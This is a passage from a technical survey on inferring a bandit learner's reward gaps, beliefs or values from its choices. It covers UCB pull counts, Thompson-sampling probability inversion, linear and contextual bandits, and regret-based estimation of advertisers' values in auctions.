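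Fan and Glynn's central limit theorem, which gave the error bars for rankings, also shows how precise these estimates are. A small relative error in the count produces half that relative error in the gap, because the gap depends on the square root of the count. For an inferior arm with n pulls, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the arm's rewards. This equals the standard error of an average of n rewards, so the count-only estimate achieves the best possible rate in typical long runs. The action sequence still helps check that the learner follows UCB, but it adds little precision.

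In simulations in Appendix F of their paper, Guo and colleagues compared their UCB estimator with the count-only formula, using two arms with a gap of 0.5 and between 500 and 1,000 rounds. They tested C₀ values of 0.2, 0.75, 1 and 1.5, but did not try √2 or set the constant from the learner's actual bonus. The runs were also so short that, for the learners in their main experiments, the best arm's width, which the formula leaves out, would still be between a third and a half of the gap. The simulations show what can happen when the constant is wrong and the run is short, but not whether the error goes to zero with the right constant.

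Pull counts also stabilise for some randomised learners. *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves this for inferior arms and for a unique best arm. However, the inequalities at the last switch hold only for a learner that always pulls the arm with the highest score.

### Where the unit comes from

Suppose the observer knows that the learner uses UCB but not how large its bonus is. The learner's score for an arm is the arm's average reward plus m × √(2 log T / n), where m is unknown. If every reward and m were twice as large, every score would double and the learner would make the same choices. The same is true in Han and colleagues' equations for the noise-free counts, where each gap appears only divided by the size of the bonus.

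The counts of 9,628, 310 and 62 therefore fit any row of this table:

| Multiplier m | Gap of B | Gap of C | C's gap divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Only the ratio of 2.5 is the same in every row. The assumed bonus sets the unit of the gaps, and a longer record from the same learner would not change that. From the ratio alone, the observer cannot tell whether exchanging B for A is worth a fee of 0.3. The exchange is worth the fee in the last row but not in the first two.

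Outside information can narrow the range. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so the multiplier can be at most 2 and B's gap at most 0.4. Knowing how noisy the rewards are could also help. By Fan and Glynn's formula for long runs, halving the multiplier while keeping the noise the same would double the relative spread of an inferior arm's count across runs. An observer with many runs of the same bandit and a reliable figure for the noise could, in principle, estimate the multiplier from that spread. The unit would then come from the noise figure instead of the learner's program.

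The ratio also depends on the form of the rule. Under successive elimination, there is no best-arm width to subtract, so counts of 310 and 62 would imply a ratio of about 2.2. With the usual widths, those counts would also imply a gap of 1.09 for C, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1, so the observer could at least rule out successive elimination with those widths.

### A learner that reveals the levels

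UCB's choices never reveal the level of the rewards, but those of a win-stay-lose-shift learner do when every reward is 0 or 1. With two arms, this learner leaves each arm at a rate equal to that arm's failure rate, because it switches only after a 0. In the long run it moves from the first arm to the second as often as it moves back, so

pulls of first arm / pulls of second arm = failure rate of second arm / failure rate of first arm

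If two arms succeed 80% and 60% of the time, their failure rates are 20% and 40%, and the first arm gets two thirds of the pulls. If they succeed 60% and 20% of the time, their failure rates are 40% and 80%, and the first arm again gets two thirds. The gap in success rates is 20 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second, but even an observer who knows the learner's rule cannot use the counts to tell the two cases apart.

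The action sequence distinguishes them easily:

| In the long run | Success rates 0.8 and 0.6 | Success rates 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pulls on the first arm | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average stay on the first arm | 5 rounds | 2.5 rounds |
| Average stay on the second arm | 2.5 rounds | 1.25 rounds |
| Share of first-arm pulls followed by a repeat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of second-arm pulls followed by a repeat | 0.6 | 0.2 |

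The last two rows are the success rates themselves, so the observer gets absolute levels with no unknown scale and doesn't need to know the best arm's mean in advance. After 900 rounds in the first case, the standard errors would be about 0.016 and 0.028, the same as for someone who had seen the rewards.

This learner performs badly alone. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, it loses an expected reward of 0.2 in a third of rounds, or about 667 over 10,000 rounds, while UCB would lose about 62. Chan and colleagues show that a robot pulling the arms on the person's behalf can make up for this. The robot can infer each reward from the person's next request and follow the best possible bandit strategy, so the two together do as well as an ideal learner who sees the rewards directly. A person who does worse alone may therefore be easier for the robot to help.

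The levels come from the assumption that a reward of exactly 1 makes the learner stay. If rewards instead vary continuously and the learner stays whenever a reward exceeds some threshold, the share of repeats shows how often an arm's reward exceeds that threshold. The observer can't turn that share into an average reward without knowing the threshold and the shape of the reward distribution.

### Arms described by features

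So far, pulling one arm has given the learner no information about the others. In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. A film might have scores for humour and suspense, with the weights representing how much a viewer cares about each. Every pull helps the learner estimate the weights, so its estimate of an arm's reward can change even when it pulls a different arm. The estimators of Guo and colleagues do not apply here, because the learner's uncertainty about an arm no longer depends only on how often it has pulled that arm.

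Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, estimate the weights from a single run of a learner called phased elimination. In each phase, the learner spreads its pulls to estimate the weights well, then drops every arm whose estimated reward is too far below the best. The permitted gap halves with each phase, so an arm that remains until the last phase must be close to the best one.

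The observer starts with the arms that the learner dropped in the last phase. The rule places their rewards within a narrow range below the best reward, so the observer assigns each arm a value in the middle of that range. It then selects as many of these arms as there are features, choosing arms that point in different directions, and finds the weights that best fit the assigned rewards. If the selected arms were nearly alike, small errors in their rewards would cause large errors in the weights.

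Guha and colleagues assume that the observer knows:

- the features of every arm and which arms remained in each phase
- the learner's settings, including its elimination threshold
- the best arm and its mean reward

They note that one can use the most-pulled arm instead of the true best arm, and leave the level of the rewards undetermined. They also assume that there are enough arms close to the best one, in enough different directions. A number ω greater than 1 describes how favourable this arrangement is, and the error falls with the run length T as T^(−(ω − 1)/(2ω)). The rate is T^(−1/4) for ω = 2 and approaches T^(−1/2) for very large ω, which matches their lower bound's dependence on T. The error falls much faster than in the three-arm example because the learner keeps testing many nearly optimal arms, which all give information about the same weights.

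In simulations with 4,000 arms, the error fell roughly as T to a power between −0.41 and −0.49. For arms on an ordinary sphere, the observer's relative error was about 1% with three features and 28% with eight. The learner's own final estimate with eight features had a relative error of 114%. The observer's advantage may come partly from knowing the best arm and its reward, which the learner had to discover.

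Guha and colleagues also derived film features and user preferences from the MovieLens ratings, and simulated a learner recommending films to ten randomly chosen users. The estimated preferences had a relative error of 29% with two features and 50% with eight. At 50%, the distance between the estimated and true preference vectors is half the length of the true vector, so these estimates are still rough.

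In a contextual bandit, the available options change from round to round, as when a website has different articles to recommend to each visitor. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covers learners that face such choices and update their estimates only after a batch of rounds. The learner's estimated weights stay fixed within a batch, so each choice gives an inequality: the chosen option scored at least as high as every other available option.

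The scores depend on past rewards, which the observer cannot see. Xu and colleagues replace those rewards with the averages that a candidate set of weights would imply. This is an approximation, since the learner responded to the actual rewards, but it turns each choice into a linear constraint on the weights. Their method then finds the shortest weight vector that satisfies all the constraints. The observer has to know the features of every available option, where each batch begins and ends, and that rewards are linear in the features. The observer also has to know how the learner estimates the weights, in this case by ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimates towards zero.

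Xu and colleagues do not assume that the observer knows how heavily the learner weights its exploration bonus, and they choose that weight themselves. This leads to the same unit problem as with UCB, because doubling the assumed bonus weight doubles the right-hand side of every constraint and so doubles the estimated reward weights. For Thompson sampling learners, they set the bonus term to zero. Taken literally, the procedure would then always return weights of zero, which satisfy every constraint and form the shortest possible vector. The results they report for those learners must therefore depend on details that the published formula leaves out.

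The method reproduces the behaviour of UCB learners well. In a simulation with 20 batches of 1,000 choices, Xu and colleagues reran the learner with the estimated rewards, and it made the same choice as the original learner 88.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% when rerun with the true rewards. Estimates from a Bayesian method that treats the learner as an experienced expert gave 82.7%. With only the first half of the record, the figures were 84.2% for the new method and 75.2% for the Bayesian one, so modelling the learning matters more when the learner is still a novice. These percentages measure agreement between choices, not how close the estimated reward weights are to the true ones.

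## Recovering a learner's beliefs from its choice probabilities

When a UCB learner switches arms shows how far apart its average observed rewards are, but these averages can differ from the true means. Guo and colleagues treat this discrepancy as an error. Petriconi and colleagues instead recover the learner's estimates, using the probabilities with which a randomised learner, such as a Thompson sampler, chooses each arm.

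### Believed and true rewards

The true means affect a learner's choices only through the rewards it has seen. If two bandits with different true means have given the same rewards so far, the learner has the same beliefs in both and chooses with the same probabilities. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) describes the true reward as what an agent ought to be optimising, and its beliefs as what it appears to be optimising. An observer needs the beliefs to predict the learner's next choice, and the true means to pick an arm for themselves.

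Beliefs can also be systematically wrong. Suppose B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the learner tries B a second time only if the first reward was 1. In 40% of cases, its average for B stays at 0. In the other 60%, the two rewards average 0.8 in expectation. The expected average across all cases is therefore 0.48, below the true mean of 0.6.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that many standard bandit algorithms produce sample means that are biased downward. This happens because the learner pulls an arm less after unlucky rewards, so its low average is less likely to be corrected than a luckily high one. The bias is small for an arm that has been pulled many times, as the best arm usually has, so the learner tends to overestimate the gap between the best arm and an inferior one. However, *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or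 negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can be positive if the data also determine when the learner stops or which arm one examines. An observer who uses the most-pulled arm as the reference is letting the data determine which arm to examine.

### Two arms under Thompson sampling

Suppose the learner's beliefs about two arms are independent normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The difference between the learner's two draws is then normal, with mean m₁ − m₂ and standard deviation √(s₁² + s₂²). The learner pulls the first arm whenever this difference is positive, so

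P(first arm) = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, a study of human exploration, calls the denominator "total uncertainty". The choice probability is also the learner's degree of belief that the first arm is better.

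An observer who knows this probability and the two standard deviations can solve for the believed gap:

m₁ − m₂ = √(s₁² + s₂²) × Φ⁻¹(P)

If both standard deviations are 0.1, the combined one is about 0.141. The table shows the believed gap for three probabilities, and how the estimate changes if the observer misjudges the probability by half a percentage point.

| True probability | Believed gap | Estimate if the probability is 0.005 too low | Estimate if it is 0.005 too high |
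|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.138 | 0.144 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.999 | 0.44 | 0.36 | No finite value |

The normal distribution function is almost flat where its value is near 1, so very different gaps lead to nearly the same behaviour. If the learner picks one arm with probability 0.99 and the observer sees 100 independent choices, there is a 37% chance that the learner never picks the other arm. The observed frequency is then 1, and the estimated gap is infinite.

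With two arms, the learner always chooses the one with the higher estimate more often, but with three it may not. Suppose it estimates two arms at 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a third at 0.49 with a standard deviation of 1. It picks the third arm about 47% of the time and each of the others about 26%, because the uncertain arm often produces the highest draw. The observer then needs to know the standard deviations even to rank the learner's estimates.

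### A formula for more than two arms

The exact Thompson sampling probabilities for three or more arms have no simple inverse. Petriconi and colleagues therefore work with an approximation from Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*. An arm wins when its draw exceeds the highest draw among the others, which is random. Menet and colleagues treat the draws as independent and replace this random maximum with a fixed threshold κ that is the same for every arm:

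probability of arm *a* ≈ Φ( (believed mean of *a* − κ) / standard deviation of *a* )

κ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The justification given is that the highest of many draws varies little, which is less convincing when there are only two or three arms.

Petriconi and colleagues turn this approximation into a family of learners that choose arms with exactly these probabilities. The family also allows other increasing curves in place of Φ. One of them, which they call Ψ, has a proven regret bound, whereas they say that nobody has established one for the normal version. If the observer knows the curve, the inversion has four steps:

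1. Estimate the probability of each arm in a given round.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the learner's belief about each arm.
3. Apply the inverse curve to each probability and multiply by the standard deviation. The result is the arm's believed mean minus κ.
4. Subtract this result from the one for the reference arm, which is the arm the learner pulled most often overall. The unknown κ cancels, which leaves the believed gap.

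The second step does not require the rewards. With normal noise and independent starting beliefs, the variance of a belief is

1 / (1 / starting variance + number of pulls / noise variance)

A high reward and a low reward change the learner's estimate differently but reduce its uncertainty by the same amount. If the starting variance and the noise variance are both 1, then 99 pulls reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, regardless of the rewards.

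Suppose the learner's estimates for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The threshold is about 0.747, and the normal version gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07. The third step gives 0.053, −0.147 and −0.447, so the learner believes B is 0.2 below A and C is 0.5 below A, which matches the estimates above.

A real Thompson sampler with the same beliefs would choose the arms with probabilities of about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. Applying the formula to these gives gaps of 0.26 and 0.57, both too large. With two arms, the approximation amounts to replacing √(s₁² + s₂²) with s₁ + s₂, which inflates the gap by 41% if the standard deviations are equal. A probability of 0.84 then gives a gap of 0.20 instead of 0.14, and the Ψ curve gives 0.25. The normal version's error disappears when the learner is much more certain about one arm than the other. An observer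 who knows that a two-armed learner uses Thompson sampling should use the exact formula.

### Choosing the rounds and estimating the probabilities

Probabilities close to 0 or 1 are hard to invert, so Petriconi and colleagues use only what they call relevant rounds. In these rounds, the learner pulls an arm other than the reference arm, and both arms have a probability of at least γ, a threshold the observer sets. Under the normal version, an error of 0.001 in a probability of 0.2 changes the standardised score by less than 0.004. The same error changes the score by about 0.04 at a probability of 0.01 and by about 0.3 at 0.001.

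The restriction also limits how large a gap the method can measure. If γ is 0.4, both probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. For two arms with standard deviations of 0.1, the largest gap that the normal version can return is 0.05. If γ is 0.2, the limit is 0.17. The observer gets stable estimates only when the gap is small compared with the learner's uncertainty.

If the learner updates its beliefs only between batches, the observer can estimate the probabilities from the choice frequencies within each batch. For K arms and B batches of n rounds, Petriconi and colleagues prove that every estimated probability is within

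√( log(2KB / δ) / (2n) )

of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For four arms, 20,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this margin is 9.4 percentage points with batches of 500, 6.4 with batches of 1,000 and 4.3 with batches of 2,000. The guarantee for the gaps requires γ to be more than twice the margin. Longer batches therefore allow a lower threshold, but the learner also updates less often and takes longer to respond to its rewards.

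Petriconi and colleagues also simulated an observer who gets 100, 200 or 500 extra draws from the learner's choice probabilities in every round, without changing what the learner knows. This could be done if the learner is a program whose state the observer can copy. Without such access or batches of choices, the observer can use the frequencies over the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one mixes choices from before and after the learner's beliefs changed. The researchers tested this approach but do not claim that it is guaranteed to work.

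### What the simulations found

In the batch simulations, the four arms had mean rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the noise had a variance of 1. The learner used the Ψ curve and started with the same belief about every arm, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Petriconi and colleagues ran it 100 times for 20,000 rounds with each of the three batch sizes. Longer batches gave better probability estimates and made the inversion more stable. A higher γ also made it more stable but left fewer relevant rounds. The paper shows error sizes mainly as curves. With the exact probabilities, the recovered gaps matched the learner's beliefs up to rounding.

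These results may provide little evidence about gaps of a useful size. Throughout the first batch, the learner has no reason to prefer any arm, so it gives each a probability of 1/4, and every believed gap is zero. By the end of a first batch of 2,000 rounds, it has about 500 rewards from each arm, and the standard deviation of each belief is about 0.045. If its averages are close to the true means, the probability of the second-best arm then falls to about 2%. With batches of 500, it falls to about 8%. For thresholds between 8% and 25%, most relevant rounds therefore probably come from the first batch, when the believed gaps are all zero.

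A second set of simulations used the same arms with 2,000 rounds and a γ of 0.4. Here the observer had the exact probabilities but applied the Ψ curve to learners that follow other rules:

- Thompson sampling.
- Maillard sampling, in which an arm's probability falls exponentially with its number of pulls times its squared estimated gap.
- Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which adds random noise to each arm's average, with less noise for well-tried arms, and pulls the arm with the highest total.

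The errors were largest for Maillard sampling and smallest for Thompson sampling, in the four-arm test and in a similar test with two arms. Using the normal curve instead visibly reduced the errors for Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration.

Small errors here should be interpreted with caution for two reasons. A γ of 0.4 admits only near-ties, which limits how large the errors can be. Petriconi and colleagues also kept only the runs in which the learner's probabilities stayed within 0.2 of those under the curve's own rule. With eight arms and the normal curve, only three Maillard runs met this condition.

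One of their error measures divides the total error in the relevant rounds by the number of all rounds, so it can approach zero even if the estimated gaps never improve. For example, an error of 0.1 in each of 100 relevant rounds counts as 0.005 in a run of 2,000 rounds but 0.0005 in a run of 20,000. Petriconi and colleagues warn that the low values with eight arms mainly reflect how few rounds were relevant.

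The lower bound that limits estimates of the true means does not apply to estimates of the learner's beliefs. An observer with the exact choice probabilities could recover the believed gaps exactly even after a handful of pulls, when the beliefs may be far from the truth.

### The assumed noise sets the unit

Suppose we double every mean reward, the standard deviation of the noise, and both the means and the standard deviations of the learner's starting beliefs. The learner's later estimates and their standard deviations then double too. The choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the estimates to their standard deviations, so they stay the same in every round. The observer therefore cannot determine the scale of the gaps from the choices.

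In practice, the observer's assumed noise variance sets the unit. Suppose two arms have 99 pulls each, the learner chooses one of them with probability 0.84, and its starting beliefs have the same standard deviation as the noise. The believed gap is then 0.07 if that standard deviation is 0.5, 0.14 if it is 1 and 0.28 if it is 2. The observer needs the noise variance that the learner uses to update its beliefs, which may differ from the actual variance of the rewards.

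A mistake about the learner's starting beliefs matters less than a mistake about the noise. Petriconi and colleagues multiplied the assumed starting variance of one arm by factors from 0.25 to 4 and found that the errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gathered data. After 99 pulls with a noise variance of 1, raising the starting variance from 1 to 4 changes the belief's standard deviation by less than half a percent. Doubling the assumed standard deviation of the noise nearly doubles the belief's standard deviation, and more pulls do not reduce this proportional error.

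In some models, knowing the noise variance is not enough to determine the unit of the believed rewards. In *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, the learner multiplies the standard deviation of each belief by a factor before drawing from it. An observer who does not know this factor can recover only the believed gap divided by it. As with an unknown UCB bonus, the observer can still recover ratios of gaps if the factor is the same for all arms.

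### Following beliefs over time

Hüyük and colleagues reconstruct how a decision-maker's beliefs change over a whole record of decisions. They study contextual bandits, and their main application is liver transplants. When a donor organ arrives, the decision-maker chooses a patient from the waiting list. Eight features, such as the patient's age and blood-test results, describe each possible match. The decision-maker has beliefs about how much weight each feature should get. The observer sees the available matches and the choices but not the rewards.

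Their first method assumes the decision-maker updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. It starts with a guess about the true weights and the initial beliefs, then simulates rewards the decision-maker might have received. Each set of rewards implies a path of beliefs. The method favours paths that fit the observed choices, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats.

This method estimates the true weights as well as the beliefs, because the updating rule links changes in belief to rewards. The same link exists in an ordinary bandit. After 100 pulls of an arm, the next reward moves the learner's estimate by about a hundredth of the difference between the reward and that estimate. An observer who measured the move exactly could work out the difference, but an error of 0.001 in the measurement would become an error of about 0.1 in the inferred reward.

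The second method drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs change in small random steps. It recovers the path of beliefs but not the true weights.

Hüyük and colleagues' main test used real patient and organ features and seven simulated decision-makers, each of which made 500 choices between two patients. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in the eight believed weights, averaged over time and then over five runs.

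| Simulated decision-maker | Bayesian updating | Small random steps | Fixed, correct beliefs | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.252 | 0.477 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.395 |
| Optimistic, similar to UCB | 0.121 | 0.152 | 0.241 | 0.391 |
| Greedy | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.248 | 0.385 |
| Learns the true weights suddenly, halfway through | 0.234 | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.238 |
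| Learns at a steady rate | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.238 |
| Learns, then forgets | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.238 |

The third column gives the errors of standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the decision-maker knows the true weights from the start. The last column gives the errors from guessing that all the features count equally. The Bayesian-updating method did best for the three learners that update in this way, and the more flexible method did best when the beliefs changed in some other way. Splitting the record into five or ten periods and analysing each separately usually gave larger errors than assuming fixed beliefs, probably because each period contained too few choices.

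Some of the differences are weak evidence. For the learner that forgets, the difference between 0.140 and 0.154 is about one standard error. The fixed-beliefs method should have done well for the decision-maker that knows the true weights, since its assumption is correct there. Its error was 0.252, but with a standard error of 0.24, so one or two bad runs may explain most of it. The Bayesian-updating method received the correct values for the reward noise and the randomness of the choices, so the test does not show whether an observer could find the unit.

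Hüyük and colleagues then applied the flexible method to 2,500 organ arrivals from American transplant records. They report each feature's share of the total weight, which does not depend on the unit. Two blood measures, creatinine and INR, became more important during the 2000s, after the United States introduced a severity score based partly on them in 2002. Bilirubin, also part of the score, did not gain importance until 2008. The researchers suggest clinical reasons for the delay, but they warn against running the method on a dataset and then looking for explanations of whatever trends appear. They recommend using it to test a hypothesis stated in advance, such as whether a new guideline changed practice.

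## Inferring values when the learning rule is unknown

To recover gaps or beliefs, the observer has so far needed to know the learner's rule, or at least the curve that turns its beliefs into choice probabilities. But often the observer knows only that the learner did reasonably well.

### What low regret implies by itself

Suppose the learner's average regret per round was at most e. Since regret adds up gaps times pulls, UCB's 310 pulls of B and 62 of C in 10,000 rounds mean that

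0.031 × gap of B + 0.0062 × gap of C ≤ e

Neither term can be negative, so B's gap is at most e/0.031 and C's is at most e/0.0062. The UCB learner's actual average regret was 0.0093. An observer who knew this could conclude that B's gap is at most 0.3. C's gap would be at most 1.5, which is no help when all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

These limits assume that A is the best arm. If it isn't, the same reasoning limits the gap between A and the best arm to less than 0.01, because A got 96% of the pulls. Low regret therefore does show that A is either the best arm or very close to it.

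It sets no lower limit on the other gaps, because a learner has no regret when all the arms are equally good. It doesn't rank B above C either, since gaps of 0.3 for B and 0 for C produce the same average regret, 0.0093, as gaps of 0.1 for B and 1 for C. This failure to rank B and C can happen with a real learner, as explore-then-commit has low regret but pulls the two arms equally often.

The observer also needs a value for e. If it comes from a theoretical guarantee, it will usually be much larger than the actual regret. The review article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the guarantee for Exp3, a randomised learner that has low regret even when rewards follow no fixed distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, its average regret is at most 2.63 × √(K log K / T), where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. With three arms and 10,000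 rounds, this is about 0.048. The limit on B's gap then rises to 1.5, and the observer learns nothing about the size of either gap.

### Adding known payments

Low regret implies much more when the observer knows part of each payoff. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies advertisers who bid for positions next to search results. The search engine knows what everyone bid, how likely users are to click on an ad in each position, and what each click cost, so it can work out how many clicks a different bid would have won and at what price. The only unknown is how much a click is worth to the advertiser.

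Regret has a slightly different meaning here. It is the payoff the bidder would have earned from the best fixed bid against its rivals' actual bids, minus the payoff it earned.

Suppose a bidder wins half of its auctions and pays 0.20 per auction on average, counting the ones it loses. If a win is worth v, its average payoff is 0.5v − 0.20. A higher fixed bid would have won 70% of the auctions at an average cost of 0.32, and a lower one would have won 30% at a cost of 0.10. If the bidder's average regret is at most e, neither alternative can beat its actual payoff by more than e:

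Higher bid: 0.7v − 0.32 ≤ 0.5v − 0.20 + e, which gives v ≤ 0.6 + 5e

Lower bid: 0.3v − 0.10 ≤ 0.5v − 0.20 + e, which gives v ≥ 0.5 − 5e

If the bidder has zero regret, a win is worth between 0.50 and 0.60 to it, because it paid 0.50 each for wins it could have gone without and chose not to buy more at 0.60 each. The range widens as the observer allows for more regret.

| Regret allowed | Possible value of a win |
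|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.85 |

Regret can be negative because a bidder who changes its bid at the right moments can earn more than it would with any fixed bid. At a value of 0.55, this bidder earns 0.01 more per auction than it would have with either alternative.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of value and regret that fit the record the "rationalizable set". Every alternative bid adds an inequality like the two above, so considering more bids can shrink the set but never enlarge it. For example, if a slightly higher bid would have won 60% of the auctions at a cost of 0.255, then v is at most 0.55 + 10e. When regret is zero, this lowers the upper limit from 0.6 to 0.55. When regret is 0.02, the new limit is 0.75, which is looser than the existing limit of 0.7. Small changes of bid are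 therefore informative only when the bidder's regret is close to zero.

The method gives both a lower and an upper limit on v because all three bids depend on that same unknown. In the bandit, each arm has its own unknown mean, and the means could all be equal. The payments for the bids differ by known amounts, and no value of v makes all three bids equally good. The payments also supply the unit, as prices can for an informed chooser, so the result is an amount of money per win.

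An observer who needs a single figure can take the value with the smallest regret. In the example, that value is 0.55. This choice requires an extra assumption, since every other pair in the set fits the record just as well. Hartline treats the regret as a second unknown because an analyst may be willing to assume that it is low without knowing how low.

Hartline also considers the case where the observer cannot calculate the results of other bids. If the learner explores enough and the observer knows the probability of each choice, the observer can estimate them from the record. The observer divides each observed payoff by the probability of the choice that led to it, so the payoff of a bid made 5% of the time is multiplied by 20. The estimates are right on average, but they can be very noisy for rare bids, which makes the limits on v noisy too.

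Even a search engine may have to work with a sample, because there are too many auctions to recalculate. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of (log N)/N, where N is the number of sampled auctions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes eight times as many auctions. An earlier method assumes that the bidders are in equilibrium, meaning that each one's bid is the best response to the others', and its error shrinks faster only by a factor of the cube root of log N.

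The stronger assumption that the bidder has low "swap regret" narrows the range further. Swap regret, as Hartline describes it, compares the bidder's payoff with what it would have earned by consistently replacing one bid with another, such as bidding 0.5 every time it had bid 0.4. A bidder with low swap regret also has low ordinary regret, so any value consistent with low swap regret is also consistent with low ordinary regret.

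### Advertisers and estate agents

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Bing. They chose advertisers who changed their bids up to several times an hour and so probably used bidding software. For each ad, they picked the value that minimized the advertiser's regret as a share of the best fixed bid's payoff.

For about 30% of an advertiser's ads, this regret was practically zero or negative. For the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. The researchers think the bidding had settled for the ads in the first group, while the software was still learning for the others. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of the estimated value of a click.

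High regret can result from changes in a click's value as well as from learning, because the method assumes that a click was worth the same all week. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that this assumption may have failed for the few ads whose average bid was above the estimated value. They could not check their estimates because they had no record of what clicks were worth to the advertisers.

Budgets can make it impossible to infer a value. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) studies estate agents who bid for advertising space on Zillow, an American property site. Most had small budgets, and the platform kept them from overspending by entering them in only some auctions.

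Suppose the bidder in the example can spend only 0.10 per auction. The lower bid costs exactly that and wins 30% of all auctions. At the original bid, the platform would enter the bidder in half of the auctions, and the bidder would win 25% of all auctions. At the higher bid, the bidder would win 22%. All three bids cost 0.10 per auction, so the lower bid is the best of the three no matter what a win is worth. If the bidder chooses it, the observer learns only that a win is worth at least 0.33, since otherwise the bidder would do better to stay out.

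Jalaly and colleagues also point out that regret inferred this way is a lower bound on the bidder's actual regret. The method picks the value that gives the bidder the lowest regret, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the bidder did well.

### A test with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people whose values they knew because they had assigned them. Participants competed in groups of five for five ad positions, with a new auction every second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player.

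Half of the groups used the generalised second-price rule, common in search advertising, under which a bidder pays just enough to keep its position. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which sets payments so that bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. The researchers discarded the first 750 of the 1,500 auctions as a learning phase. For each player, they then picked the value between 1 and 60 coins that gave the lowest regret, and compared it with estimates from methods that assume the bidders are in equilibrium.

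| Payment rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Lowest regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.38% |
| Second-price | Lowest regret | 25.51% |
| Second-price | Assumes that the average bid is the best response to the others' bids | 28.94% |
| Second-price | Assumes an equilibrium with the same prices as VCG | 30.60% |

The errors are root mean squares, as a percentage of the true value. Only the difference between 25.51% and 30.60% was significant at the 5% level. The weaker assumption therefore did at least as well as the stronger ones. This is plausible because the players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more and more often as the game went on.

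All the methods were rather inaccurate, however. For a player with a value of 33 coins, an error of 25% is about 8 coins, which is more than the 6-coin gap between neighbouring values.

The errors were much larger for players with low values. Under VCG, they were about 40% for a value of 21 coins and 13% for a value of 45. The players with the highest value lost less than 6% of the payoff they could have had from the best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. A player with a low value does best by accepting the worst positions, but Nisan and Noti think people find this frustrating and bid too much to try to win. Under the second-price rule, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, putting it at about 29 coins, because bidding badly had the same effect on the estimate as valuing clicks more highly. An observer who did not know the true values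 could not have detected this error from the estimate alone.

Jalaly and colleagues argue that this may be less of a problem outside the laboratory, where frustrated bidders can leave. They also blame minimising regret as a share of the payoff, which favours high values because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger payoff. The second explanation doesn't fit the 2018 results, because Nisan and Noti minimised absolute regret and still overestimated the low values.

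Nisan and Noti reduced the errors significantly by averaging all the candidate values, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. Hartline reports that a later method based on a similar idea predicted people's behaviour better than classical models in several experiments. Another method in this line of work was better at predicting how bidders would respond to changes such as a different supply of ad space.

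### What a wrong rule costs

An observer who does not know the learning rule could also guess it and use the methods that require one. Chan and colleagues simulated learners to test how much harm a wrong guess does. The learners chose among four arms that paid either 0 or 1, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

In the first experiment, the observer saw five choices and updated its beliefs about the success rates, once with the correct model of the learner and once with a model of an informed chooser that usually picks the best arm. Chan and colleagues then measured the log-density that the observer's beliefs assigned to the true success rates. This figure is 0 before any choices, so a negative result means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

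| Actual learner | Correct model | Model that ignores learning |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

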